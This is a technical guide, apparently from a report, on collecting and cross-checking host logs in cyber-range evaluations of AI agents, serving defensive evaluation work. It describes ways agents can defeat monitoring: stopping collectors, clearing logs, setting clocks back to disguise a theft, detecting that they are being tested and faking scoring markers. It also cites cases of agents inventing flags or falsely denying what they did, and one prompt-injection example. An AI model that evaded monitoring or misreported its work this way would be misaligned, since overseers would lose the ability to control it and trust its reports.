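| Sign | Possible innocent causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats stop | A crash, a restart, a network fault or a paused machine | The hypervisor's log and the traffic capture |
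| The collector stops or its settings change | An update or a setup script | Which process made the change, and its parents |
| Record numbers are missing | A full buffer or a network fault | The loss counters and the target's local log |
| The remote copy has records that the local log lacks | Routine deletion of old log files | The deletion settings and the dates of the missing records |
| The network capture has a connection that the host log lacks | A missing rule, event loss or a faked address | Records from the machine at the other end |

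A heartbeat from `audisp-remote` shows only that the plugin and the connection work. The loss test described earlier, which starts a numbered program once a second, checks the whole path from the kernel to the remote copy. Adding the machine's boot ID, which changes at every restart, helps distinguish a restart from a collector that stopped while the machine kept running.

Configuration events are stronger evidence because they identify a specific change. The Linux kernel logs changes to audit rules, and Sysmon logs changes to its own configuration. Windows writes event 1102 when someone clears the security log and event 4719 when someone changes the audit policy. Since the evaluator has no reason to clear the log or change these settings during a run, any of these events deserves attention. Immediate forwarding gives the event a good chance of reaching the remote copy even if the target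 sends nothing afterwards.

A gap in the record numbers doesn't prove tampering, because overload also causes gaps. A gap during a network scan, with a rising loss counter, is probably due to overload. Records that stop just after an ordinary user's process becomes root are more suspicious, although the exploit may have crashed the machine.

In ADS-24, defending agents could block a host's traffic to other subnets. In some episodes, a bug caused the block to also stop the host's alerts from reaching the central server. The dataset marks these episodes. Without that mark, an analyst could have blamed the attacker for the missing alerts.

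The evaluator can learn what ordinary failures look like by crashing a target, disconnecting its network and overloading its collector on a copy of the range, then noting the signs each failure leaves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tests its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable it.

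### Risks that collectors create

Log collection can also make a range easier to break into. Suppose a setup script passes a database password as a command-line argument. The audit rule that records program starts saves the password in the target's log, where an agent that gains root can read it. If the same password works on a second server, the agent has a route that exists only because the evaluator was recording. After setup, the evaluator should search the logs for every password and flag in the range, then clear the local logs before taking the snapshot for the runs. Simulated administrators should avoid putting passwords on a command line.

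Root can also learn secrets from the collector's settings, because the audit rules for a target host contain the canary file's path and the key `canary`. Neutral key names help a little, but the path remains visible. It is therefore worth placing at least one canary string in a file that no rule mentions and checking the transcript for it.

The management service is a more serious risk, because some monitoring servers can send commands as well as receive records. In ADS-24, the Wazuh server could shut down machines and block their traffic. An agent that took over such a server could control every host connected to it, and the agent's score would measure the monitoring system's weaknesses instead of the range's defences. The package proxy in the OpenAI incident is a warning, since it was also a supporting service that the agents could reach. A log server should run as few services as possible,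 stay outside the range's Windows domains and be unable to run commands on targets. Each target should have its own credential for sending logs, valid for a single run.

Collectors can also reveal to an agent that it is in a test. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains that a model that suspects a test may take actions it otherwise wouldn't. auditd and Sysmon reveal little by themselves, because many companies run them. A log server named after the evaluator, or a program that starts every second with the argument `witness-4817`, is much more conspicuous. The evaluator can choose names that a company's own monitoring would use, and ask a model to examine an idle target for signs of a test.

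### Using the record during a run

AISI discovered its July incident when general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving a test system over the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

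AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it said it could resume most evaluation activity. Forwarded host records can support real-time monitoring. An unexpected change to a collector, a lost heartbeat or a connection from a target to an outside address could each trigger an alert to a person during the run.

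Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, treats monitoring as part of the test harness and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how agents could misuse their tools and network access, giving agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and testing the emergency shutdown.

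The shutdown test should include the host records. Switching off a virtual machine erases its memory, including any records the collector hasn't sent. If the evaluator cuts the machine's outside connections, pauses it and saves its memory before switching it off, an investigator may still recover those records.

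## Aligning clocks and matching host events to the transcript

Once the host records are stored, the evaluator has to work out which tool call caused which event. Matching them by time can cause errors, because every machine in a range has its own clock and collectors take their timestamps at different moments. An agent can send several short commands in two or three seconds, so an error of that size is enough to attach an event to the wrong call.

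### What each timestamp means

Most of these timestamps come from a wall clock, the clock that gives a machine's date and time and that an administrator can set.

| Source | Clock | What the time refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The harness's own machine | When it sent the tool call, and when the output returned |
| auditd | Host's wall clock, in milliseconds | The start of the system call |
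| eBPF tracer | Usually time since boot, in nanoseconds | When the eBPF program ran at its hook |
| Sysmon | Host's wall clock, in UTC | When the event occurred |
| osquery event table | Host's wall clock, in whole seconds | Roughly when the event occurred |
| osquery state table | Host's wall clock | When the query ran |

A transcript should contain a start time and an end time for each tool call. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logger that writes one event when a call starts and another when it completes or fails. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the assistant OpenClaw timestamps each result but only sometimes records how long a shell command took. When it does, the evaluator has to subtract that duration from the timestamp to find the start time. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can export the wait for permission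 and the tool's execution as separate periods. Host events should be matched to the execution period, because a command leaves no traces on a host before it runs.

Moore (2018), in *What time do the auditd timestamps represent?*, explains that the kernel captures the audit timestamp at the start of a system call, before the call does any work. This makes little difference for most calls, but it can mislead when a call waits. If a listener calls `accept` at 14:00 and the first connection arrives at 15:00, the audit record of that connection is dated 14:00. An eBPF program that runs when the call returns gives the right time.

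The kernel also takes audit times from a coarse clock that it updates only at each timer tick, so a time can be up to 4 milliseconds old on a kernel with 250 ticks per second and up to 10 milliseconds old on one with 100. Davis (2018), in *What do the auditd timestamps represent?*, traced one process with both auditd and strace, a tool that reads a finer clock. In strace's output, the process closed a file at 10:51:15.290244 and then exited. But auditd recorded the exit at 10:51:15.289, so merging the two logs by time would show the process closing a file after it had ended.

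Moore thought such gaps came mainly from the two tools reading the time at different moments, but he was answering an earlier example. In this one, the close came first no matter when each tool read its clock, so the coarse clock is the better explanation. A 2025 kernel patch by Schaufler shows that the audit code still uses the coarse clock.

### From time since boot to wall-clock time

The file-open tracer shown earlier calls `bpf_ktime_get_boot_ns`, which returns the nanoseconds since the system booted, including time the machine was suspended (eBPF Docs, *Helper function bpf_ktime_get_boot_ns*). The similar function `bpf_ktime_get_ns` leaves out suspended time (eBPF Docs, *Helper function bpf_ktime_get_ns*), so the evaluator has to check which one a tracer uses.

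To convert either to a date and time, the reader needs one moment at which it knows both clocks:

wall-clock time = event's time since boot + (wall clock − boot clock)

If the boot clock reads 5,400.000 s when the wall clock reads 14:00:00.000, an event at 5,461.250 s happened at 14:01:01.250. A program can't read both clocks at exactly the same instant, so it reads the boot clock twice, with the wall clock in between:

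```python
import time

before = time.clock_gettime_ns(time.CLOCK_BOOTTIME)
wall   = time.clock_gettime_ns(time.CLOCK_REALTIME)
after  = time.clock_gettime_ns(time.CLOCK_BOOTTIME)

difference = wall - (before + after) // 2
```

The error is at most half the gap between the two boot readings, normally a few microseconds. If the gap is much larger, something interrupted the program, and it should try again.

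This difference is worth saving once a second throughout the run. Gradual corrections speed up or slow down both clocks equally, so the difference changes only when something sets the wall clock to a new time. If it drops by 3,600 seconds between two readings, something set the wall clock back an hour in that second.

On Linux hosts that use systemd, the journal may already contain suitable pairs. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) lists a wall-clock time, a monotonic time and a boot ID among the core fields of a journal record. The monotonic time excludes time spent suspended, so it matches the second eBPF function directly but matches the first only if the machine was never suspended.

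### Measuring a clock's offset

The clock offset is the host's clock minus the harness's clock at one moment, so a positive offset means the host is ahead. The evaluator can measure it by running a marker on the host. A marker is a harmless command with a unique argument, such as `/bin/true sync-0001`, that the collector is certain to record.

The marker has to reach the target through a management channel that the agent can't use. Many hypervisors provide one through a small service inside the virtual machine that accepts commands only from the hypervisor. An SSH login over a separate network also works, but it adds an open port to the target.

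Suppose the harness sends the marker at *s* and gets the reply at *r*, both on its own clock, and the host logs the marker at *h*. The command ran at some moment between *s* and *r*. If it ran immediately, the offset is *h* − *s*, and if it ran just before the reply, the offset is *h* − *r*. Therefore

*h* − *r* ≤ offset ≤ *h* − *s*

If a marker is sent at 100.000 s, logged at 102.340 s and returned at 100.180 s, the host's clock is between 2.160 and 2.340 s ahead. The midpoint is 2.250 s, with an error of at most 0.090 s. If the logged time comes from auditd on a kernel with 100 ticks per second, the upper limit should be about 0.011 s higher to allow for the coarse clock and the rounding to milliseconds.

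The width of the range of possible offsets equals the round-trip time, so a marker with a shorter round trip gives a more precise estimate. If the harness sends a second marker at 101.000 s, the host logs it at 103.280 s and the reply arrives at 101.060 s, the offset is between 2.220 and 2.280 s. Sending ten markers in a row and keeping the one with the shortest round trip takes a few seconds and often removes most of the uncertainty.

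### Drift over a long run

Clock drift is the rate at which the offset changes. It is usually given in parts per million (ppm), where 1 ppm is one microsecond per second. At 20 ppm, a plausible figure for an ordinary computer clock, the change over GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy is

15.4 × 3,600 × 0.00002 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security, and a clock drifting at 20 ppm would be off by about 3.1 seconds after that time. Short experiments hardly need a correction. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), each run on the ADS-24 network lasted two hours, in which the same clock would drift 0.14 seconds. These figures assume that the other clock is perfect. Two clocks drifting at the same rate in opposite directions separate twice as fast.

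A long run therefore needs more than one marker at the start. To keep drift error below 10 milliseconds at 20 ppm, the harness has to send a new set of markers every 500 seconds. Between sets, the evaluator can assume the offset changed at a steady rate. If the offset was 2.250 s at 10:00 and 2.262 s at 10:10, it was about 2.256 s at 10:05.

### Keeping time in an isolated range

Computers normally correct clock drift with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which compares the local clock with a time server. A range without internet access can't reach public time servers, so its clocks drift unless the evaluator provides another time source. The simplest is often the physical host's clock, which most hypervisors can pass to their virtual machines without using the network. An NTP server inside the range also works, but it adds a service that the agent can reach.

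Windows domains complicate clock alignment because each forest, a group of domains that trust each other, has its own time source by default. Domain members take their time from a domain controller, and the controllers ultimately follow one machine in the forest. Zero Energy had three forests, so by default it would have had three time sources. The evaluator should give all three the same reference and make sure only one mechanism sets each clock. If both the hypervisor and the domain's time service set a clock and their times differ, the clock can jump back and forth.

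Synchronization reduces the clock offsets, but markers are still needed because an agent that takes over the machine at the top of an Active Directory forest can change the time on every Windows host below it.

### When a clock jumps

When a target is restored from a snapshot that includes memory, its clock usually resumes from the time of the snapshot and may be days behind until a time service corrects it. The evaluator should write the first markers after that correction and start the agent only after the markers. Saving a target's memory during a run can cause a smaller lag, since the clock may stop while the machine is paused, so the evaluator should write a new marker after each pause.

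Restoring a snapshot that includes memory also repeats identifiers. The boot ID, the time since boot and the next audit serial number continue from their saved values, so twelve runs from one snapshot can contain twelve different events with the same host name, boot ID and serial number. Adding a run ID to each record when it reaches the log server makes it possible to tell these events apart.

Agents can have a legitimate reason to change a clock. Kerberos, the main login protocol in Windows domains, by default rejects a request if the two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. An agent on a Kali machine that is an hour off gets a clock skew error, and the standard remedy is to copy the domain controller's time. If the harness takes its timestamps on that machine, the transcript's times jump too. The harness should run elsewhere or measure time with a clock that nobody can set.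 Some tools can show a false time to a single program instead of changing the machine's clock, which doesn't affect the host's records but changes any time the program prints into the transcript.

An agent with root could also set a target's clock back two hours, steal a file and then restore the time, so that the theft appears to predate the run. Two audit rules record most such changes. They have to go before `-e 2` in the rule file:

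```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S settimeofday,clock_settime,adjtimex,clock_adjtime -F key=clock
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S stime,settimeofday,clock_settime,clock_settime64,adjtimex,clock_adjtime,clock_adjtime64 -F key=clock
```

Time services use some of these calls for routine corrections, so the log will contain harmless matches. Windows logs security event 4616, which includes the old and new times, when the system time changes.

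When a host's clock jumps, the evaluator divides its log at that point and calculates a separate offset for each part. eBPF times need no division if the evaluator compares the markers directly with the boot clock and ignores the wall clock. Within one log, audit serial numbers and Windows event record numbers keep increasing even when the clock jumps, so the evaluator can use them to find where each part begins. The log server's arrival times provide another check, because an event can't happen after its record arrives. If a record dated 16:00 arrives at 14:00, the host's clock was at least two hours ahead.

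### Matching events to tool calls

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that operating systems don't automatically link their events to an agent's actions, and that the software running the agent has to pass a stable identifier into the tools and logs. Anthropic's toolkit can do this by adding a trace ID to the environment of every shell command. Audit records don't include a program's environment, so with auditd the harness has to put the ID in the arguments, for example by starting each command with `env CALL=0042 bash -c`. The ID distinguishes identical commands when an agent repeats one dozens of times.

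But the agent can read the ID and change it, and it doesn't travel to the targets. Most of the matching therefore relies on the records themselves:

1. **Correct the times.** Convert each timestamp to the harness's clock and keep the margin of error with it.
2. **Open a window around each call.** The window runs from the moment the harness sent the call to the moment the output returned, extended at both ends by the margin of error. Keep events that fall outside every window, because background jobs produce them.
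3. **Match the command text.** On the attack machine, the first shell often has the agent's whole command as one argument. Later records can look different, because the shell expands `cat /etc/sh*` to `cat /etc/shadow` and divides a pipeline into several programs. If the harness keeps one shell open for the whole run, only these later records exist.
4. **Follow the process lineage.** Starting from each match, add all descendants, however late they appear. The process's start time, or its GUID on Windows, prevents errors when the system reuses an ID.
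5. **Cross to other hosts through connections.** Find the record on the other machine with the same source address, source port, destination address and destination port at a compatible time. Then follow the lineage of the process that accepted the connection.
6. **Cross through files and scheduled tasks.** If a matched process writes a scheduled command, look for a later process started by the scheduler with that command.

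If a router or proxy replaces addresses and ports, the evaluator also needs that device's connection table for the fifth step. A source address can also be false, as in Zero Energy, so the machine that owns the address should have its own record of opening the connection.

The Linux audit system assigns a session number at login, which makes the fourth step easier. In the sample records Lawler presented, a program from a login session has `ses=3`. Processes inherit the number from their parents, so it groups the commands from one login even after the original shell has exited.

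### The example path, event by event

The following invented run uses the four-step path from a web server to a second host. The attack machine's clock is 0.10 s ahead of the harness, the web server's is 2.25 s ahead, and the second host's is 1.50 s behind. These are the tool calls that matter:

| Call | Sent | Returned | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 14:00:00.0 | 14:00:00.3 | Start `listen.sh` in the background |
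| 42 | 14:01:00.0 | 14:01:02.0 | Run `exploit.py` against the web server |
| 43 | 14:05:00.0 | 14:05:40.0 | Scan the second host for open ports |
| 44 | 14:19:59.5 | 14:19:59.7 | Give the listener an `ssh` command to pass on |

The hosts recorded eleven relevant events. The connection times come from eBPF programs, which timestamp an outgoing connection when it starts and an incoming one when the receiving program accepts it.

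| Event | Host | Recorded time | Corrected time | What happened | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack machine | 14:00:00.20 | 14:00:00.10 | `listen.sh` starts | Text of call 41 |
| 2 | Attack machine | 14:01:00.20 | 14:01:00.10 | `python3 exploit.py` starts | Text of call 42 |
| 3 | Attack machine | 14:01:00.60 | 14:01:00.50 | Python connects to the web server from port 41822 | Same process as 2 |
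| 4 | Web server | 14:01:02.85 | 14:01:00.60 | A web server process accepts a connection from port 41822 | Addresses and ports of 3 |
| 5 | Web server | 14:01:03.05 | 14:01:00.80 | `sh` starts under user ID 33 | Child of the process in 4 |
| 6 | Web server | 14:01:03.25 | 14:01:01.00 | The shell connects to the attack machine from port 50310 | Same process as 5 |
| 7 | Attack machine | 14:01:01.15 | 14:01:01.05 | `listen.sh` accepts a connection from port 50310 | Addresses and ports of 6; same process as 1 |
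| 8 | Web server | 14:05:12.25 | 14:05:10.00 | A setuid program starts with effective ID 0 | Descends from 5 |
| 9 | Web server | 14:05:12.65 | 14:05:10.40 | `cat` opens `/etc/shadow` as root | Descends from 8 |
| 10 | Web server | 14:20:02.25 | 14:20:00.00 | `ssh` connects to the second host from port 50877 | Descends from 8; text of call 44 |
| 11 | Second host | 14:19:58.70 | 14:20:00.20 | The SSH server accepts a login from port 50877 | Addresses and ports of 10 |

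Call 41 returned after 0.3 seconds, but its listener was still running 20 minutes later. At 14:05 the listener sent the web server's shell a prepared list of commands, which produced events 8 and 9. The only tool call in progress at that moment was the port scan, so matching by time alone would attribute the root access to the scan.

The shell in event 5 has no ancestor in the agent's session. Its parent processes lead back through the web server to process 1 on that machine. The connection in events 3 and 4 ties the shell to the agent, but this link is weaker if the web server process was handling several visitors at once, because any of their requests could have started the shell. Event 6 confirms the link here, since the new shell connected straight back to the agent's listener.

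Without the clock correction, the second host appears to accept the login 3.55 seconds before the web server opens the connection. An evaluator who required the connection to come before the login would reject a true match. The table leaves out a step between events 9 and 10, when the agent cracked the password on the attack machine.

### Why cause is better evidence than time

A process has to exist before it can start a child, and a machine has to open a connection before another can accept it, whatever the clocks show. Timestamps alone are much weaker evidence of how events are related. If the margin of error is 90 milliseconds, they can't establish the order of two events recorded 50 milliseconds apart on different hosts. Even when the order is known, the first event may have nothing to do with the second.

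Evaluators can also use causal links to correct the clocks, because a host can't accept a connection before another host opens it. In the example, the attack machine opened the exploit's connection at 14:01:00.60 on its own clock, and the web server accepted it at 14:01:02.85 on its clock, so the web server's clock is at most 2.25 s ahead. The web server then opened the shell's connection back at 14:01:03.25, and the attack machine accepted it at 14:01:01.15, so the web server's clock is at least 2.10 s ahead. The markers give an offset of 2.15 s, which is within these limits. An evaluator who forgot to send markers, or whose markers stopped when the agent took over a host, can still bound the offset this way if connections went in both directions.

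Some events have no causal link, such as those in separate shells on different servers. If the margins of error on their timestamps overlap, the evaluator should leave their order unspecified. A report that lists all events in a single sequence can suggest an order that nobody has established.

### AgentSight

AgentSight, a monitor that Zheng and colleagues tested on three programming jobs, automates part of this matching on the agent's own machine. One set of eBPF programs attaches to the encryption library and copies messages between the agent and the language model in plaintext. Another set records program starts, file opens and connections by the agent and its descendant processes.

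AgentSight then links each model response to the events that follow it using three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event occurred within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the event's arguments include a file name, address or command from the response. A second language model then checks the linked events for suspicious behavior. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a programming agent send `/etc/passwd` to another server. AgentSight captured 521 events and reduced them to 37, and the second model identified the attack.

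Bao, Liu and colleagues repeated the overhead test in *AgentLoupe* (2026), with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs per job. AgentSight slowed the jobs by 1.7% to 4.5%, close to the 2.9% average that Zheng and colleagues had measured.

AgentSight's main limit for a cyber range is that it watches one machine and records only the agent's descendant processes there. In the example, it could record events 1, 2, 3 and 7, but nothing on the web server or the second host. It also relies on the model's messages and the agent's commands being on the same machine, but many harnesses call the model from elsewhere. The evaluator already has those messages in the transcript, so it is simpler to match the transcript to the host records by process lineage and arguments.

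Bao and colleagues describe another gap, in which an agent adds a command to the scheduler and exits, and an hour later the scheduler runs the command, which opens a remote shell. The shell doesn't descend from the agent, and the delay is far longer than any time window. Their tool, AgentLoupe, labels each exchange with the model. The label passes from a labelled process to any file it writes, and from that file to any process that later opens or runs it. In a test of this attack, the labels linked the remote shell to the request that caused it. AgentLoupe slowed three jobs by 4.5% to 8%.

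*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way, but without reading the model's messages. It marks a file only if the write succeeded, and the mark remains when the file is renamed. In the test, a script renamed a marked file and an unrelated process later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions, on two kinds of processor, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%. The marks are kept in kernel memory, so they are lost after a restart and can be lost when memory runs short.

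Both tools can produce false links. Agent-Warden marks a parent process when a marked child exits, even if the parent never used the child's output, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often their labels are wrong. The problem would probably be worse on a target. If every process that received data from the attack machine got a label, the web server would get one and pass it on to every file it wrote for simulated users. Searching the stored records for the file that connects two processes is slower, but it lets the evaluator check each link.

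### Several agents on one machine

Some agents delegate work to others that run at the same time. Their tool calls overlap, so a host event often falls within the time window of more than one call. Suppose six agents share an attack machine and each has a command running 20% of the time, independently of the rest. When one agent's command causes an event, the chance that at least one of the other five also has a command running is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

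The transcript has to show which agent delegated each task. OpenClaw logs the call that creates a subagent and can record which session started the subagent. Anthropic's toolkit places a subagent's tool calls under the call that launched the subagent. On the attack machine, the evaluator can give each agent its own Linux account or container, so that every host event carries a user ID or cgroup that identifies the agent. On the targets, all the agents' connections come from the attack machine's address, but the evaluator can use the source port to trace a connection to one process on that machine, and so to one agent. Giving each agent a separate network address makes this easier.

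Agents can still share results. If one steals a password and writes it to a shared file, and another uses it to log in, the login comes from the second agent's call but depends on the first agent's work. Recording both links is more accurate than crediting only one agent.

Simulated users, backup jobs and setup scripts need the same treatment. The evaluator should give them their own accounts and addresses where possible, and log when each one starts. Matching their events first leaves fewer to explain. Any remaining event that fits neither the agent nor a known program should stay unassigned, because attaching it to the nearest tool call would hide a missing record or an unknown route.

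## Deciding whether a run's record is sound and settling disagreements

After matching host events to tool calls, an evaluator may find a claimed break-in with no host record, or a root shell missing from the transcript. Either could come from the agent's behaviour or from a recording fault. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know how reliable the record was at that moment and must have decided beforehand how reliable it had to be. An evaluator who sets that standard after seeing the scores could choose one that excludes inconvenient runs.

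### Acceptance rules

Checking a short list of conditions catches most faults in a run's record. The limits below are examples. A range needs a tighter clock limit if its score depends on the order of nearly simultaneous events.

| Condition | Example limit | What the evaluator can't conclude if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collector health | Records or heartbeats from every host at least every 20 seconds | That nothing happened on that host during the gap |
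| Event loss | No missing events in calibration at the busiest expected rate, and no rise in the loss counters during the run | That nothing happened in the seconds when a counter rose |
| Clock error | At most 0.1 seconds between each host and the harness | The order of events on different hosts that are closer together than the combined error |
| File paths | A path for at least 95% of file references, and for every one that could involve a credential or canary file | That nobody touched a particular file |
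| Configuration | The same collector versions and rules in every run | That two runs are comparable |

The condition on file paths matters because read and write records don't contain the file's name. If the record of the process opening the file is missing, the evaluator knows that the process read something but not what.

A failed condition needn't invalidate the whole run. The evaluator can mark a short gap in the log as unreliable and reject the run only if the gap could change the score. A script can apply these rules before anyone looks at the result, which removes the temptation to be stricter with surprising runs.

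### A study that used five sources

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, applied rules of this kind to AI agents on Linux. They recorded each run with auditd, an eBPF collector, a Sysdig capture, inotify, and fanotify, a related kernel service that reports file activity. They merged every source except inotify into a graph of processes and files, and used inotify as an independent check on the order of events.

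They accepted a run only if every required source had produced records, no source had reported a drop or overflow, and the Sysdig capture had ended properly. At least 95% of file references also had to resolve to paths, and the merging software had to keep every write to the files under study. All 236 runs without an attack passed, and every relevant path in them was resolved.

This is good evidence that the five collectors worked on those tasks, but little evidence that the rules would catch a bad run, because none of the runs were bad. The agents also ran under an ordinary account with less than one processor core, and the study assumed that they couldn't interfere with the monitoring. An agent that becomes root in a range can do more damage. An evaluator can test the rules on a copy of the range by stopping a collector, overflowing its queue and removing an audit rule in separate runs,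 then checking that the rules reject each run.

Chen and colleagues separately tested whether the collectors recorded the operations that mattered. They performed four operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions) on four kinds of file, and all 16 combinations appeared in the graph. One of the nine references to open files in this test didn't resolve, because it was a connection that `auditctl` uses to communicate with the kernel. With only 89% of references resolved, the test would have failed the 95% rule even though everything it needed had been recorded. Chen and colleagues therefore judged it by whether each operation appeared in the graph.

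A percentage threshold can also be too lenient. In a run with 2,000 file references, a 95% rule allows 100 unresolved ones, and one of those could be the only read of the credential file, so the rule needs a second part about the files that affect the score.

### Rejected runs can bias the score

Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of 12 runs, and in four of those eight it uses its root access to stop a collector. If the evaluator discards every run with a stopped collector, the success rate falls from 67% to 50%, and the agent has lowered its measured ability by tampering. The evaluator should instead count those four runs as successes, because a correct flag is still good evidence that the agent reached the objective, but mark the route as unknown and report the tampering separately.

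Faults that the agent didn't cause are easier to handle. Chen and colleagues keep invalid runs on file with the reason and never count them as negative results. An evaluator can also show how much the missing runs could change the result. For example, GPT-6 Astra had one interrupted run on Zero Energy, so its success rate over all 12 runs would have been 92% if that run had failed and 100% if it had succeeded.

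### Four ways to compare transcript and host record

For any single step, the transcript either reports it or doesn't, and the host record either contains it or doesn't.

| Transcript | Host record | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the step | Contains it | The step happened, or the record belongs to someone else's activity | Trace the recorded process back to the agent's command |
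| Reports the step | Doesn't contain it | An invented or misread success, a lost event, a missing rule or a deleted record | Read the loss counters for that moment, then repeat the step on a copy of the host |
| Omits or denies it | Contains it | A background job, shortened output, an omission by the agent or another program's activity | Follow the process lineage, then read the full tool output |
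| Omits it | Doesn't contain it | The step didn't happen, or both sources missed it | Compare disk copies and search the traffic capture and canary strings |

Even when both sources seem to agree, the evaluator has to check that they describe the same action. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, ran into this problem in one of 90 trials. They gave 15 models a simple data task in a folder with a planted Python file named after a standard module. If Python loaded the planted file instead of the real module, the planted code wrote a marker file and the task continued normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the folder and the marker.

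In that trial, the marker file existed but the planted code had never run. The agent had inspected and rewritten the planted file, started Python from another folder, and then saved its own report under the marker's name. A check based only on the marker's state would have wrongly counted this trial as an execution, although it gave the right answer in the other 89.

In the same experiment, the agent often didn't report host activity. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and 49 of these ended without any mention of the security problem. Three final reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial with 19 recorded executions. Python loads modules without announcing it, so the agent may not have noticed, and the evaluator should read the tool outputs before drawing conclusions about the agent's honesty. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker, so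 an evaluator who checked only the finished folder could also be misled.

Yang and colleagues counted an execution only when the file record and the command history both confirmed it. This works when each execution happens during a command the agent sent, but in a range it would miss executions by scheduled tasks and listeners.

Claims with no host record are sometimes false. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), found that three of 13 tools invented flags in the same challenge. In another challenge, a tool ended its run because its software found flag-formatted text in the model's own output. Comparing the submitted flag with the real one catches both errors. A claim such as "I became root on the file server" has no reference answer to compare it with, so the evaluator has to look for the effect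 on the host.

If a step is missing from both sources, the evaluator may have no reason to suspect that it happened unless a later result depends on it. For example, if neither source shows how the agent obtained a correct flag, at least one of them is incomplete or the flag was available by a route that nobody considered.

### When silence counts as evidence

A missing record lowers the probability that a step happened, and lowers it more when the collector rarely misses such events. Suppose an evaluator thinks a claimed step is 90% likely before looking at the host log, and the collector misses 2% of events of this kind. Of 1,000 such claims, 900 are true, and the collector misses 18 of those. The other 100 are false and leave no record. The evaluator finds no record in 118 cases, and the step happened in 18 of them, or about 15%.

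If the collector misses half of these events, 450 true claims leave no record alongside the 100 false ones. The step then still has a 450/550, or 82%, chance of having happened. In general, if *p* is the probability beforehand and *m* is the chance that the collector misses the event,

*P*(happened, given no record) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

This assumes that a step that didn't happen leaves no record. The assumption fails if ordinary activity can look like the step, for example when an administrator's root shell resembles the agent's. The assumption matters even more when there is a matching record, because it implies that a single match proves the step happened. If the step is 50% likely beforehand, the collector misses 2% of such steps, and unrelated activity produces a similar record 20% of the time, a match raises the probability only to 83%.

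*m*, the chance of a miss, is the hardest number to get right. Calibration measures how often the collector loses events that its rules cover, but an agent may use a route that the rules don't cover. If there is a 30% chance of that, and the collector loses 2% of the events its rules do cover, the total chance of a miss is about 31%. A missing record then lowers confidence in a claim from 90% to only 74%.

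The miss rate also has to be the rate at the time of the claimed event. In the earlier example of a two-second burst, the collector lost 0.18% of events over the whole run but 90% during the burst. Suppose a claim about an event in the burst seems 90% likely before anyone checks the log, and the log has no record of it. Using the whole-run rate lowers that probability to about 2%, but using the burst rate lowers it only to 89%, so the missing record is very weak evidence against the claim.

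A second expected record helps only if the collector could lose one without losing the other. If it independently misses each record half the time, it has a 25% chance of missing both, and finding neither lowers the claim's probability to 69%. If one full buffer would destroy both, the probability stays at 82%. Records on different machines are more useful because they don't share a buffer.

The initial 90% should be based on past runs if possible, such as how often the same model's claims of root access were true when the record was sound. If the evaluator can only guess, it is worth trying a higher and a lower value too. For a missing record to lower the probability of a claim from 90% to below 5%, the collector must miss fewer than about 0.6% of such events, including those its rules don't cover. After an agent gains root on a host, the evaluator usually can't estimate the miss rate *m*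 and has to rely on evidence from outside that host.

### How AgentCyberRange confirms a compromise

Some benchmarks avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring the agent to leave proof on each machine. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open benchmark with eight ranges and 156 internal hosts. After compromising a host, the agent has to create a file with a given name in `/tmp`. To prove root access, it has to create the file in `/root`, where ordinary users can't write. A verifier periodically checks these directories on each host and counts the host as compromised when it finds the file.

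This is much better than accepting the agent's word, and it works for routes the designers didn't foresee. But a marker proves only that something wrote a file. An attacker who can write files through a flaw in a web application could create the marker in `/tmp` without getting a shell. If the application runs as root, the attacker could create it in `/root` too.

The hosts are Docker containers, so an agent that reached the Docker service or the physical host's disk could also create every marker without attacking the targets. Under the agent's instructions, markers placed through Docker, mounts or the hypervisor "do not count. The scorer can tell." Liu and colleagues don't explain how the scorer can tell, and the verifier they describe only checks for the marker file.

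The evaluator could enforce the rule with a host record of each marker's creation, including the process that wrote the marker and that process's user ID, cgroup and lineage. A marker from a legitimate attack should come from a process inside the target's container that descends from the exploited service or from a login with stolen credentials. A marker placed through Docker would come from a process that the Docker service started, and one placed through a mount would come from a process outside the target's container. The collector has to run on the physical host to record all three.

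The benchmark's web tasks have a stricter check. For a database attack, the agent has to extract a random canary string. The verifier then compares the address the agent attacked with the known flaw's address, so the agent doesn't get credit for a different flaw of the same type. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on observable evidence may undercount partial progress and alternative routes. They manually check findings outside the benchmark and report them separately.

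### Separating the agent from the range's defences

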